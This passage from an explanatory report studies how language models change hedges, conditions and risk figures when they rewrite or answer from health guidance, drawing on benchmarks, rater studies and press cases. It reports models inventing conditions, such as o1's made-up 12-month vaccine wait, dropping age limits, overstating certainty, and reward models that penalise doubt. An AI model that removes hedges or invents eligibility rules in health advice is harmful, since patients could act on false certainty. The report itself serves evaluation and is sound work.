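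For official guidance, the two standards usually agree, because a panel has already weighed the evidence and chosen wording to match. If a Cochrane summary uses "may" to signal low certainty, a paraphrase that deletes the word misreports both the source and the evidence. The standards differ again when the guidance is out of date. It therefore makes sense to record whether a qualifier changed before judging whether the evidence justifies the change. The measures below address only the first step.

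### Scoring the strength of a causal claim

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) used a four-level scale that condenses the coding from the press release studies.

| Level | Type of claim | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "Walking is not linked to falls." |
| 1 | Correlational | "Walking is linked to fewer falls." |
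| 2 | Conditional causal | "Walking may prevent falls." |
| 3 | Causal | "Walking prevents falls." |

A scorer assigns a strength level to the source and to the paraphrase, then compares them. The paraphrase exaggerates if its level is higher, downplays if it is lower, and keeps the source's strength if the levels match.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example. A paper reported that a higher intake of magnesium "is associated with a reduced risk" of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. That claim is level 1. A news story wrote that the findings "suggest" that eating more magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". This is level 2, so the story exaggerates. A tweet that read "#Magnesium saves lives" is level 3.

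The news story added two hedges and still moved up the scale, because "may have health benefits" implies a cause. Someone who only counted hedges would have called it more cautious than the paper. The final label also doesn't show the size of the change, so the story and the tweet both count as exaggeration. A paraphrase that denied any link would be at level 0 and count as downplaying, even though it contradicts the paper.

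The scale can also count a justified change as exaggeration. For example, the USPSTF changed "associated with" (level 1) to "reduces the risk" (level 3) in its own summary of the aspirin statement, and randomized trials support the stronger verb.

Wright and Augenstein trained small language models to apply the scale to 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts. Based on experts' coding, 144 of the releases exaggerated the main finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 did neither. The best model scored 61 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The hardest pairs were those with a direct causal claim in one text and a conditional one in the other, such as "prevents" and "may prevent", which is the same change that occurs when a summary drops a hedge.

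### Finer labels and raters who disagree

A paraphrase can be stronger than the original in one way and weaker in another, which a single scale cannot show. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore used separate labels for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Raters with degrees in relevant fields labeled 800 pairs, each a finding from a paper and a version of it from the news or Twitter.

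In one pair, the paper linked fathers' conversations about weight to dieting and unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The reported version suggested that parents in general could cause eating disorders by talking to their kids about weight. The claim became causal and more general, but "could" made it less certain. The generality label is especially useful for health advice because it can show when a condition has been lost, in this case the limit to fathers.

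The raters often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for generality on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement had been very low in pilot tests where each rater gave all four labels at once, so the researchers split the work into separate tasks.

Disagreement between raters can make unchanged claims look changed. For causality and certainty, raters labeled each text separately, and the researchers then compared the labels. Suppose two texts make the same claim and each label has an 80% chance of being right. Both labels will be right for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of such pairs, so about a third of the unchanged pairs will seem to have changed. Wührl and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several raters' labels and giving more weight to more reliable raters. They report changes in causality for 54% of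 pairs and in certainty for 60%, but some of these changes are probably still noise.

They also gave the raters' instructions to Llama 2 and two Mistral models. These mostly did worse than small models trained for each task. Later studies use much stronger models, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

Mijatović and colleagues tried a coarser measure that gives each Cochrane plain-language summary one of three labels. A summary is labelled conclusive if it reports moderate- or high-quality evidence, inconclusive if the evidence is weaker, and unclear if it has no evidence to report or no clear conclusion. On 213 recent summaries, GPT-4o gave the same label as the experts 74.2% of the time. Labelling every summary inconclusive would have matched the experts 51.6% of the time.

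The researchers conclude that GPT-4o agreed with the experts' final labels as well as individual experts agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.57 in both cases. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a third expert settled disagreements to produce the final labels. An individual expert would probably match those labels more often than another expert's labels.

Raters had trouble classifying phrases such as "may help" and "probably works". The scheme's most important distinction is between inconclusive and conclusive findings, which in Cochrane's standard sentences separates "may" from "probably". A single label for a whole summary also cannot show which of its findings lost a hedge.

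### How a model judge compares two texts

Belem and colleagues first tried scoring the certainty of each text separately with an existing classifier. It gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver was important in a disease, and 0.999 to one in which the findings "strongly support" the same idea. Because the weaker wording already scored near the maximum, the stronger wording could barely raise the score, so the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts directly.

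1. The judge sees the source and the rewrite only as Text A and Text B.
2. It gives its reasoning, then states which text presents the main finding more confidently. The options are clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B.
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because the order can affect a model's choice.
4. If both answers favor the same text but by different amounts, the milder answer stands. If they favor opposite texts, the pair counts as a tie.

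Between 7% and 18% of the pairs received conflicting answers, depending on the task and the model that did the rewriting. A stronger model reviewed these pairs, called half of them ties and could not decide on another third. Treating them all as ties therefore seems reasonable, though it probably hides a few real changes.

The researchers also tested an early version of the judge on sentences that models had edited to lower, raise or preserve certainty. It detected 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs where the edit was meant to leave certainty unchanged, nine of them as increases. If the final version makes similar mistakes, a low distortion rate, such as GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5% on X-ray sentences simplified for patients, could consist largely of false alarms. False alarms on that scale could not explain rates of 60%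 or 70%.

### What low agreement among raters undermines

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and kept the ratings of the 129 who passed quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, so about 11 people rated each pair. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

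The researchers then measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average of the other people's. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. People scored 0.34 on average, and the judge scored 0.47. But the people disagreed with each other so much that scoring higher than their average is a modest standard.

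An average can be dependable even when individual ratings are not. If *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters, a standard formula for the reliability of their average is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25 and *k* = 11, the result is about 0.79. This is only a rough guide, because alpha is not quite the quantity the formula assumes.

Low agreement between raters makes a verdict on any single paraphrase less reliable, and it is a reason to distrust a gap of a few percentage points between two models. It matters less for findings about the direction of change across hundreds of sentences, because random disagreements largely cancel out. But averaging cannot remove an error that most raters share.

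Ordinary readers may agree even less than these raters did. Every rater had a degree and, to take part, had to choose the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples. All 240 pairs were based on scientific findings, so no comparable group checked the judge on X-ray sentences.

Peters and Chin-Yee's coders agreed much more often, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95. They were experts who applied written rules about features such as tense, which are easier to agree on than how sure a sentence sounds. But the statin and cherry juice examples show that a change of tense is a poor guide to whether a summary will mislead someone.

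### Why a dropped condition can go unnoticed

Consider two invented sentences:

> Low-dose aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack in adults aged 40 to 59 who are not at raised risk of bleeding.

> Low-dose aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack.

The second version omits the age range and the bleeding exception, but it is no more confident than the first. Belem and colleagues' judge would therefore be correct to answer "No clear difference", and the pair would count as free of distortion.

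Losing numbers can affect the score almost as little. One source reported that 242 patients (4.7%) stopped taking one blood thinner because of bleeding, compared with 95 (1.7%) on another treatment. The rewrite said only that "significantly more patients" had to stop. The judge scored the change −0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no change in certainty.

The judge can also score a change in the force of a recommendation as a change in certainty. It gave −1 to a rewrite that changed advice about longer exercise sessions from "is recommended" to "it is suggested that" people "should aim" for them. Weaker advice is worth detecting, but a health agency would need to know whether the model had changed the advice or the confidence in the evidence.

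The table shows which losses each measure is designed to detect.

| Measure | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | "in adults aged 40 to 59" goes | "slightly" goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee's three features | No | No | No |
| Four-level causal scale | Yes | No | No |
| Wührl and colleagues' labels | Yes | Yes, as greater generality | Not reliably |
| Conclusiveness of a whole summary | Only if the summary changes class | No | No |
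| Belem and colleagues' judge | Yes | No | No |

Belem and colleagues considered an older set of classifiers that included one for conditions. That classifier had performed poorly, partly because its training data contained few examples of conditions, so they left it out of their controlled tests.

Omissions are hard to detect because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. If the source supports every sentence in a summary, a check that looks only for such support will pass the summary even if it omits a condition that the reader needs.

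Their method instead changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary alone and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the summary falls. If the aspirin statement's "60 years or older" becomes "70 years or older", a summary that mentions 60 should become much less probable, while one that gives no age should stay about as probable as before. The researchers repeat this with several replacements, since any one of them could have an unusual effect. They call the approach promising, but the main remaining difficulty is achieving semantic invariance, which roughly means that rewording without changing the meaning should not affect the score.

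### Checking each qualifier in turn

A person's overall rating can also miss a lost condition. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied collections of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a summary with two accurate sentences out of three scores 0. It scores 0.67 if its sentence scores are averaged.

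Zhang and colleagues had five models judge every sentence in four collections. The human labels tended to match the average of the sentence scores better than they matched the strict rule. This was true for all five models in two collections and for three of the five in the other two. The researchers also reviewed sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had accepted, and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unfaithful. They studied unsupported statements, not omissions, but a clinician who gives an aspirin leaflet one overall rating could plausibly make the same mistake and approve a leaflet that leaves out the bleeding exception.

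Checking each qualifier separately avoids this, but it takes more preparation.

1. Someone who understands the guidance has to list its qualifiers before seeing the paraphrase. Otherwise a fluent paraphrase can make a missing exception easy to overlook.
2. They then have to decide which qualifiers the intended readers need. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, treats this as a separate question from whether the summary includes the information.
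3. Each qualifier needs its own verdict. *OmitEHR* distinguishes content that is absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. Replacing aspirin's 10% threshold with "higher risk" would fall in the middle category.
4. A second check has to look for additions, because a list based on the source cannot reveal a new claim, such as the word "safe" in LLaMA 3.3's summary of the dulaglutide trial.
5. At least two people should score a sample independently and report their agreement for each kind of qualifier. They will probably agree more about a missing age limit than about a weakened hedge.

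The second step is the hardest to automate. OmitEHR learns what belongs in a summary from summaries that clinicians wrote. The same approach could go wrong with public health advice, because people who write for the public also drop qualifiers. If they regularly left out the bleeding exception, a system trained on their work would learn to treat it as unnecessary. It would be safer for the panel that issued the advice to mark the conditions that every short version must keep.

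Results for different qualifiers should also stay separate, because a paraphrase that keeps eight of nine qualifiers scores 89% whether the missing one is "probably" or the bleeding exception. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) recommends testing health summaries for faithfulness, preserved uncertainty, coverage and readability together. The tests have to include readability because a model could keep every qualifier by copying the source word for word.

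## Whether conditions and risk figures survive in public health guidance

In public health guidance, the most important qualifier is often a condition, such as an age limit, a dose or an exception for pregnancy. The best evidence that models change qualifiers comes from studies of research abstracts and X-ray reports, which seldom tell readers what to do, so the results may not hold for guidance.

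LLaMA 3.3 left the dose and the 26-week limit out of its dulaglutide summary, and a model that omits those details might also omit an age limit from public health guidance. But guidance pages tend to state their conditions explicitly ("If you are pregnant, ..."), and a model may be less likely to drop a sentence that begins like that than a detail in the middle of an abstract.

In two large UK tests based on government guidance, and in Johnson and Gaissmaier's study of USPSTF advice, models answered questions from memory. The results therefore show how accurately models reproduce the conditions in official advice, but not whether they keep them in a summary. A direct test would give a model the guidance, ask for a short version and check whether it includes every condition.

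### PubHealthBench

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) built PubHealthBench from the government's public health guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were made.

1. They collected 1,150 current documents and split them into 20,488 sections.
2. A model picked out the sections that contained a recommendation. After the researchers removed very long ones, 7,946 remained.
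3. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two multiple-choice questions about each section, with one right answer and six wrong ones.
4. A model filtered out faulty questions. The researchers then removed withdrawn guidance and balanced the types of document, which left 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% of them ambiguous or invalid. The researchers therefore estimated that the highest realistic score is about 97%.

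Three of the 24 models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions. For comparison, five people without public health training scored 88%. They could use a search engine but no AI tools, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question.

The models then answered 760 of the questions without seeing any answer options. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against the original section, the correct option and five related passages.

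| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers | Free answers, guidance for the public | Free answers, guidance for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% | 60% | 35% |

No model scored above 75% on the free-answer questions, which require a model to supply the right age or interval instead of recognizing it among the options. Free answers are closer than multiple choice to what a chatbot user sees.

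Every model in the table did better on guidance for the public, which is reassuring because the public is least able to spot a mistake. But there were fairly few of these questions, and the plausible range for o1's 86% is 77% to 92%.

The judge had to fail any answer that left out a key detail or added one that was not in the passages, so it could fail an answer for including a true detail from another document. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers would have misled someone. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier and could not search the web.

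### Missing and invented conditions

Harris and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to sort the wrong free-form answers by whether they added material, omitted required points or contradicted the guidance. Omissions and contradictions were the main problems. The categories do not separate conditions from other content, so it is unclear how many of the omitted points were age limits or exceptions.

The test also gave models few chances to omit a condition. The researchers had told Llama 3.3 to write questions that included all necessary context, including the group of people and the time period. One question was when people who had the MenC meningitis vaccine at age 10 or later should get the MenACWY vaccine, which covers more strains. A parent would more likely ask when a child can have the next meningitis jab, and the model would have to mention the earlier vaccine without being prompted.

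The researchers also read some of the answers in which o1, the best model on free-form answers, contradicted the guidance. Most of the problematic answers recommended doing something too early, too late or when the guidance did not call for it.

| Subject | UKHSA guidance | o1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| MenACWY vaccine after a MenC vaccine at age 10 or over | Any interval | Wait at least 12 months, or 4 weeks if at immediate risk |
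| Close monitoring after a scabies outbreak in a care home | Until 12 weeks after symptoms began in the last known case | Four weeks after everyone has finished treatment |
| Flu that may be resistant to the drug zanamivir | Continue zanamivir and arrange urgent testing | Stop zanamivir, switch drugs and send a sample for testing |

The vaccine answer is the most worrying for anyone who measures qualifiers. The model invented a waiting period and an exception to it, so the answer reads like careful official advice. A scorer who counted conditions without checking the source would rate it above the correct answer, which has no waiting period. A teenager whose family followed the model's advice could needlessly go a year without protection.

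The scabies question asks how long monitoring should last "after" everyone has completed treatment, which can be read as asking for a period that starts when treatment ends. The guidance counts from the first symptoms of the last known case, so Llama 3.3 seems to have blurred this condition when it wrote the question.

Some conditions that a model gets wrong may be correct in another country. Harris, the lead researcher, notes in a personal blog post that health bodies around the world publish slightly different recommendations on the same topic, so a model can give a British user American advice. Guidance also changes, and 31% of the questions came from documents that the government had at least partly updated in 2024.

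### The Open Data Institute's test

The Open Data Institute, a London research organization, ran a broader test of questions about public services, including health, benefits and taxes. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 write 22,066 questions with expected answers, based on 2,781 pages from the government website gov.uk. Each question came from an imagined person with a given age, education and region. Seven of the 11 models answered 7,355 of these questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500.

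The researchers compared each answer with the expected answer. They considered checking answers directly against the gov.uk pages, but decided against it because one page can contain many conditional statements for different readers. A model judge would have to identify which conditions applied to the person asking, which they thought would make the test less reliable. That choice is understandable, but it means the test leaves out the hardest part of checking whether conditions survive.

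To score an answer, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split it into separate claims and decided which of them the expected answer supported. The score combines two quantities:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the model's answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When models saw no example answers, their mean scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The medians were higher, at 0.86 to 0.96. Most answers were therefore good, but a minority scored very badly.

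An answer can get a perfect score even if it omits a condition, because recall counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Suppose an expected answer contains five facts, one of them an exception for pregnancy. A model leaves out the exception but splits the other four facts into six claims, all of them supported. Its precision is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. Its recall is 6 ÷ 5, which the cap reduces to 1, so the answer scores 1.

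The results suggest that this matters in practice. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers made 16.6 more claims than there were facts in the expected answers. The expected answers averaged about 500 characters, so the model is unlikely to have scored 0.87 unless the judge accepted many of the extra claims as supported. The judge agreed well with people in a sample, but long answers may still have received too much credit.

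Asking for brevity did not solve the problem. Six models gave shorter answers after seeing three examples, and five of the six scored lower.

Models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions when the prompt included no examples. The Open Data Institute would like them to decline more often when they lack the answer, arguing that "no advice is better than bad advice". When guidance is conditional, asking the user's age or whether they are pregnant is often better than declining. The test scored single replies, so a useful question would have earned no credit.

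Some answers in the test also included invented conditions. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, an answer from Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. An answer from GPT-OSS-20B wrongly restricted a benefit for people raising children whose parents have died. These examples are not about health, but a made-up eligibility rule for a free vaccine could similarly deter people from getting it.

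### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, are closer to paraphrasing than either UK test because the model draws on web pages. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that some overviews put people at risk of harm.

One Google AI Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* reports that experts said patients need the opposite advice, and that following the summary could make them less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. The advice was wrong in itself, and adding a qualifier would not have corrected it.

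The other well-known case did involve missing conditions. Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned many numbers with no adjustment for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to Gizmodo's report on The Guardian's investigation. The numbers might have been correct for some people, but a reader with liver disease could compare a result with the wrong range and conclude that they were healthy.

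On January 11, the Guardian reported that Google had removed its AI summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". A Google spokesperson would not comment on individual removals but said that the company acts when summaries lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) also notes that Google removed summaries for particular phrases and left other health searches alone. The removals kept those two summaries from misleading anyone else but did not add the missing conditions to similar ones.

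The model may not have dropped these conditions. It did if the web pages it used said that normal ranges depend on sex and age, but if those pages gave only numbers, it repeated an incomplete source. The press accounts compare the summaries with what experts know, which is enough to show that the summaries were unsafe but not whether the model or its sources left out the conditions.

### When the official source changes

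The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The next day CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, in which Gounder, a physician and the network's medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects.

A test like this examines both the chatbot and its sources. The health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. If one of those agencies changed "all adults over 65 should have this vaccine" to "adults over 65 may wish to discuss this vaccine", a chatbot could repeat the new wording exactly and still give readers weaker advice than before. Medical experts might call that answer wrong, even though it would match the official page.

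The four kinds of failure call for different comparisons.

| Failure | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | The output with the text the model used | Liver test ranges, if the web pages mentioned sex and age |
| Invented condition | The output with the text, looking for additions | o1's 12-month wait between vaccines |
| Plain error | The output with the text and the medical evidence | Low-fat diet for pancreatic cancer |
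| Changed official source | The current text with earlier versions | A vaccine recommendation that an agency has softened |

Testers need to save a dated copy of the guidance and date the chatbot's answers, because both can change. The Straits Times reports that the US government's America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions within about two days (*US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026).

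Journalists have done much of this checking because outsiders have few other sources of evidence. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an AI answer causes harm, no record of it exists outside the company's platform and users have no way to report it. In November 2026, UK health charities wrote to the government's AI minister to ask for safety standards for AI health information. They also want proper monitoring of its effects on patient safety, according to Liver UK (2026), which signed the letter.

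### What "rare" means on a medicine label

A model can also lose a risk figure by replacing a number with a word, or a word with the wrong number. The European Commission recommends fixed meanings for the words that describe how often a medicine causes a side effect. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compared these meanings with how people and chatbots understand the same words. The table converts all the figures to people per 10,000.

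| Word | Commission's scale | Per 10,000 | Chatbots' average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 1,000 or more | 6,480 | 6,010 |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 | 3,620 | 5,870 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 | 1,180 | 1,760 |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 | 420 | 1,000 |
| Very rare | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 1 | Not tested | Not tested |

A side effect is officially "rare" if it occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of people who take the medicine, or 1 to 10 in every 10,000. The chatbots' average was 4.2%, or 420 in every 10,000, which is 42 times the top of the official range.

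The figures for people come from an earlier review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021). The chatbots, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They differed greatly from one another, with averages for "common" ranging from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings. But in their table, the chatbots' averages for "rare", "uncommon" and "common" were lower than people's, though still too high, so someone who asked a chatbot might be somewhat less wrong than someone who guessed. An estimate of 4% for "rare" is wrong if the word comes from a leaflet that uses the Commission's scale, but not in ordinary English, where the word has no fixed frequency.

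Those averages come from an experiment in which the researchers required the chatbots to give a number. When the chatbots could answer freely, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no number in 93% of their replies, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. They gave numbers even less often when the question was worded anxiously, so the patients most worried about a side effect were less likely to learn how small the risk was. Claude's share of replies without a number rose to 43%.

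A paraphrase that keeps "rare" but drops the figure beside it can lead readers to overestimate the risk. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who saw the word "rare" put the risk at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. Both estimates were too high. A scorer who treated "rare" and "up to 1 in 1,000" as interchangeable would miss this loss.

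### How likely and how sure

Health advice often has to convey both how likely something is and how sure experts are of that estimate. For example, the claim that a side effect is rare may rest on excellent evidence or on one small trial. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models could express both in words.

Researchers gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates, presented as predictions about cancer, severe drug reactions, floods and other events. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers then scored from 0 to 1 how well stronger phrases matched higher values, and lowered the score for phrases that a model never used.

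GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37 for certainty. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty by this measure, and most used phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words. When the researchers instead defined certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

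The test may exaggerate the problem. For a likelihood near 50%, the settings imply a standard deviation (the typical distance of estimates from their average) of about 7 percentage points in the least certain cases and 1.6 in the most certain. Even the least certain predictions were not very uncertain, so a sensible person might also have avoided the phrase "completely uncertain" and lost points for it.

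GPT-5.4's high score for likelihood is also less relevant to medicine labels than it looks. The lowest likelihood the researchers set was 5%, which counts as "common" on the Commission's scale. A model could therefore score 0.96 without having to distinguish a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 from one that affects one in 20.

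## Why qualifiers change when a model rewrites a text

Shortening is the best-supported explanation for why models make claims sound surer. Asking for news style adds to the effect, but the two together leave much of it unexplained. A model's own belief about a claim seems to matter little for ordinary research findings. Researchers often attribute the effect to training on human preferences, but most of their evidence comes from models answering questions, not rewriting texts. A rewrite can also overstate the evidence because the source text already did.

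### Shortening

Hedges make sentences longer. "The evidence suggests that walking may prevent falls" has eight words, and "Walking prevents falls" has three. A model that rewrites a text only to shorten it could therefore make a claim sound more certain.

Belem and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to predict which rewrites would sound surer than their sources. Shorter rewrites were more likely to, but news style still raised the chance after the researchers accounted for length, similarity in meaning and differences between models.

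Even when rewrites were within one word of the source's length, several models made about 45% to 55% of the sentences in the news task sound more certain. Across all five models and all lengths, the figure was 39.7%, so keeping the length similar evidently did little to prevent this.

This rules out shortening as the only cause, but it does not show that the models kept the hedges. A model can delete "may" and add a word elsewhere, or replace a hedge with something stronger of the same length. In one chain of X-ray paraphrases, the description of tiny pockets of fluid changed from "could be" there to "may be present" and then to "are present".

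Shortening also affects some hedges more than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, formal hedges became more common in the shortened video transcripts. This suggests that models don't cut hedges only to save words, since that should make all kinds rarer.

### Style

A model may change how certain a text sounds because it imitates the kind of text the user asked for. In Belem and colleagues' tests on scientific findings, an average of 26.7% of the paraphrases sounded more certain than the source, compared with 39.7% of the sentences written in news style. Asking for news style therefore seems to add about 13 percentage points, but the rate without it was already about two-thirds as high.

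Some models imitated journalists more than others did. Unlike Claude and Gemini, GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's own verbs when it wrote news.

Belem and colleagues also suggest that models learn each field's writing habits and apply them whatever the source says. Radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt, which could explain why models distorted X-ray sentences less often than scientific ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) makes this more plausible, since it found that words expressing certainty or doubt are more common in some subjects than in others in models' training data.

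Academic writing is a problem for this explanation. Academics hedge routinely, so a model that had learned their style should keep the hedges in an abstract. Yet every model inflated claims more often than it deflated them when rewriting abstracts, even though the prompts asked for an academic tone.

The prompts may explain part of the difference in distortion between scientific texts and X-ray reports. For single scientific sentences, the paraphrasing prompt included a rule against copying phrases from the source, which encourages models to replace hedges. The prompt for single X-ray sentences had no such rule. In the tests on whole documents, however, the rule applied to paraphrases of X-ray reports and not to abstracts, and distortion was still much lower in the X-ray reports, so the rule cannot explain the whole difference.

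Prompts may also explain why simplifying X-ray sentences for patients looked fairly safe in that study, which told models to preserve all clinical information and not to omit medically important details. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models preserve doubt about diagnoses, and its results were less reassuring. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 55% of the statements that the researchers tracked when it summarized clinical texts for clinicians, but only 33% when it rewrote them for patients. Uncertainty was also slightly less likely to be preserved in the patient versions, perhaps because they required heavier rewording. When models did distort uncertainty, they almost always turned a hedge into a definite statement.

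### Prior belief

If a model has learned in training that a drug works, it might turn "may help" into "helps" regardless of the source. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how sure they were. They combined the two answers into one score and compared it with how much the certainty changed when the model rewrote the claim.

The correlation between how much models believed a claim and how much they strengthened it was about −0.1 (Kendall's tau), or almost none. It would have been clearly positive if models strengthened the claims they believed and weakened the ones they doubted, so belief is unlikely to be the main reason they change qualifiers in ordinary research findings.

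Contradictions between a source and what the model has firmly learned may still matter, as Zahraei and colleagues' results suggest. The belief test could have missed this effect because probably few of its 397 findings were plainly false, and a few unusual cases would hardly affect an overall correlation.

Models may also change qualifiers because some wording is familiar, a possibility the belief test did not examine. Their training data probably contains many sentences like "exercise lowers blood pressure", and they may reproduce that wording even if they have no firm belief about the study. They have less familiar wording to reuse when they describe one patient's X-ray. The distortion persisted when the researchers set the temperature to 0, so randomness in word choice does not explain it.

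### How human ratings become a training signal

Many developers train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction for engineers, outlines the process.

1. People compare a model's answers to the same prompt and rank them.
2. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts what people will prefer.
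3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person will prefer A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

If raters choose hedged answers slightly less often, for any reason, the reward model can learn to score them lower, which discourages hedging even if raters do not object to it.

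In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models from 2023 and earlier. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they prompted much of the later concern. The researchers used an open reward model to score different phrasings of replies to questions about capital cities.

| Type of reply | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
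| With words of certainty | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| With words of doubt | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

By the formula, a 5.89-point gap between the plain and doubtful replies means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The ratings used to train it were much more even. Words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with words of doubt 9% less often than plain ones.

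The reward model seems to have turned the raters' slight preference against hedged answers into a heavy penalty, at least for one-line answers to trivia questions. Some of that preference may have been reasonable, because hedged answers may be worse in other ways.

The raters also chose plain texts somewhat more often than texts with words of certainty. This preference is consistent with the loss of hedges, since deleting "may" from a sentence leaves a plain statement.

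Zhou and colleagues also compared how versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 from different stages of training answered multiple-choice questions. Versions without RLHF used words of doubt more often than words of certainty, and versions with it did the reverse. One of the four collections of ratings included comparisons of summaries, which are closer to rewriting than multiple-choice answers are, but the main results combine all four.

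### Newer tests of reward models

Newer models still penalize doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a standard ranking. They compared direct answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

They reasoned that a capable reward model should score answers in this order:

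direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

All five reward models tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

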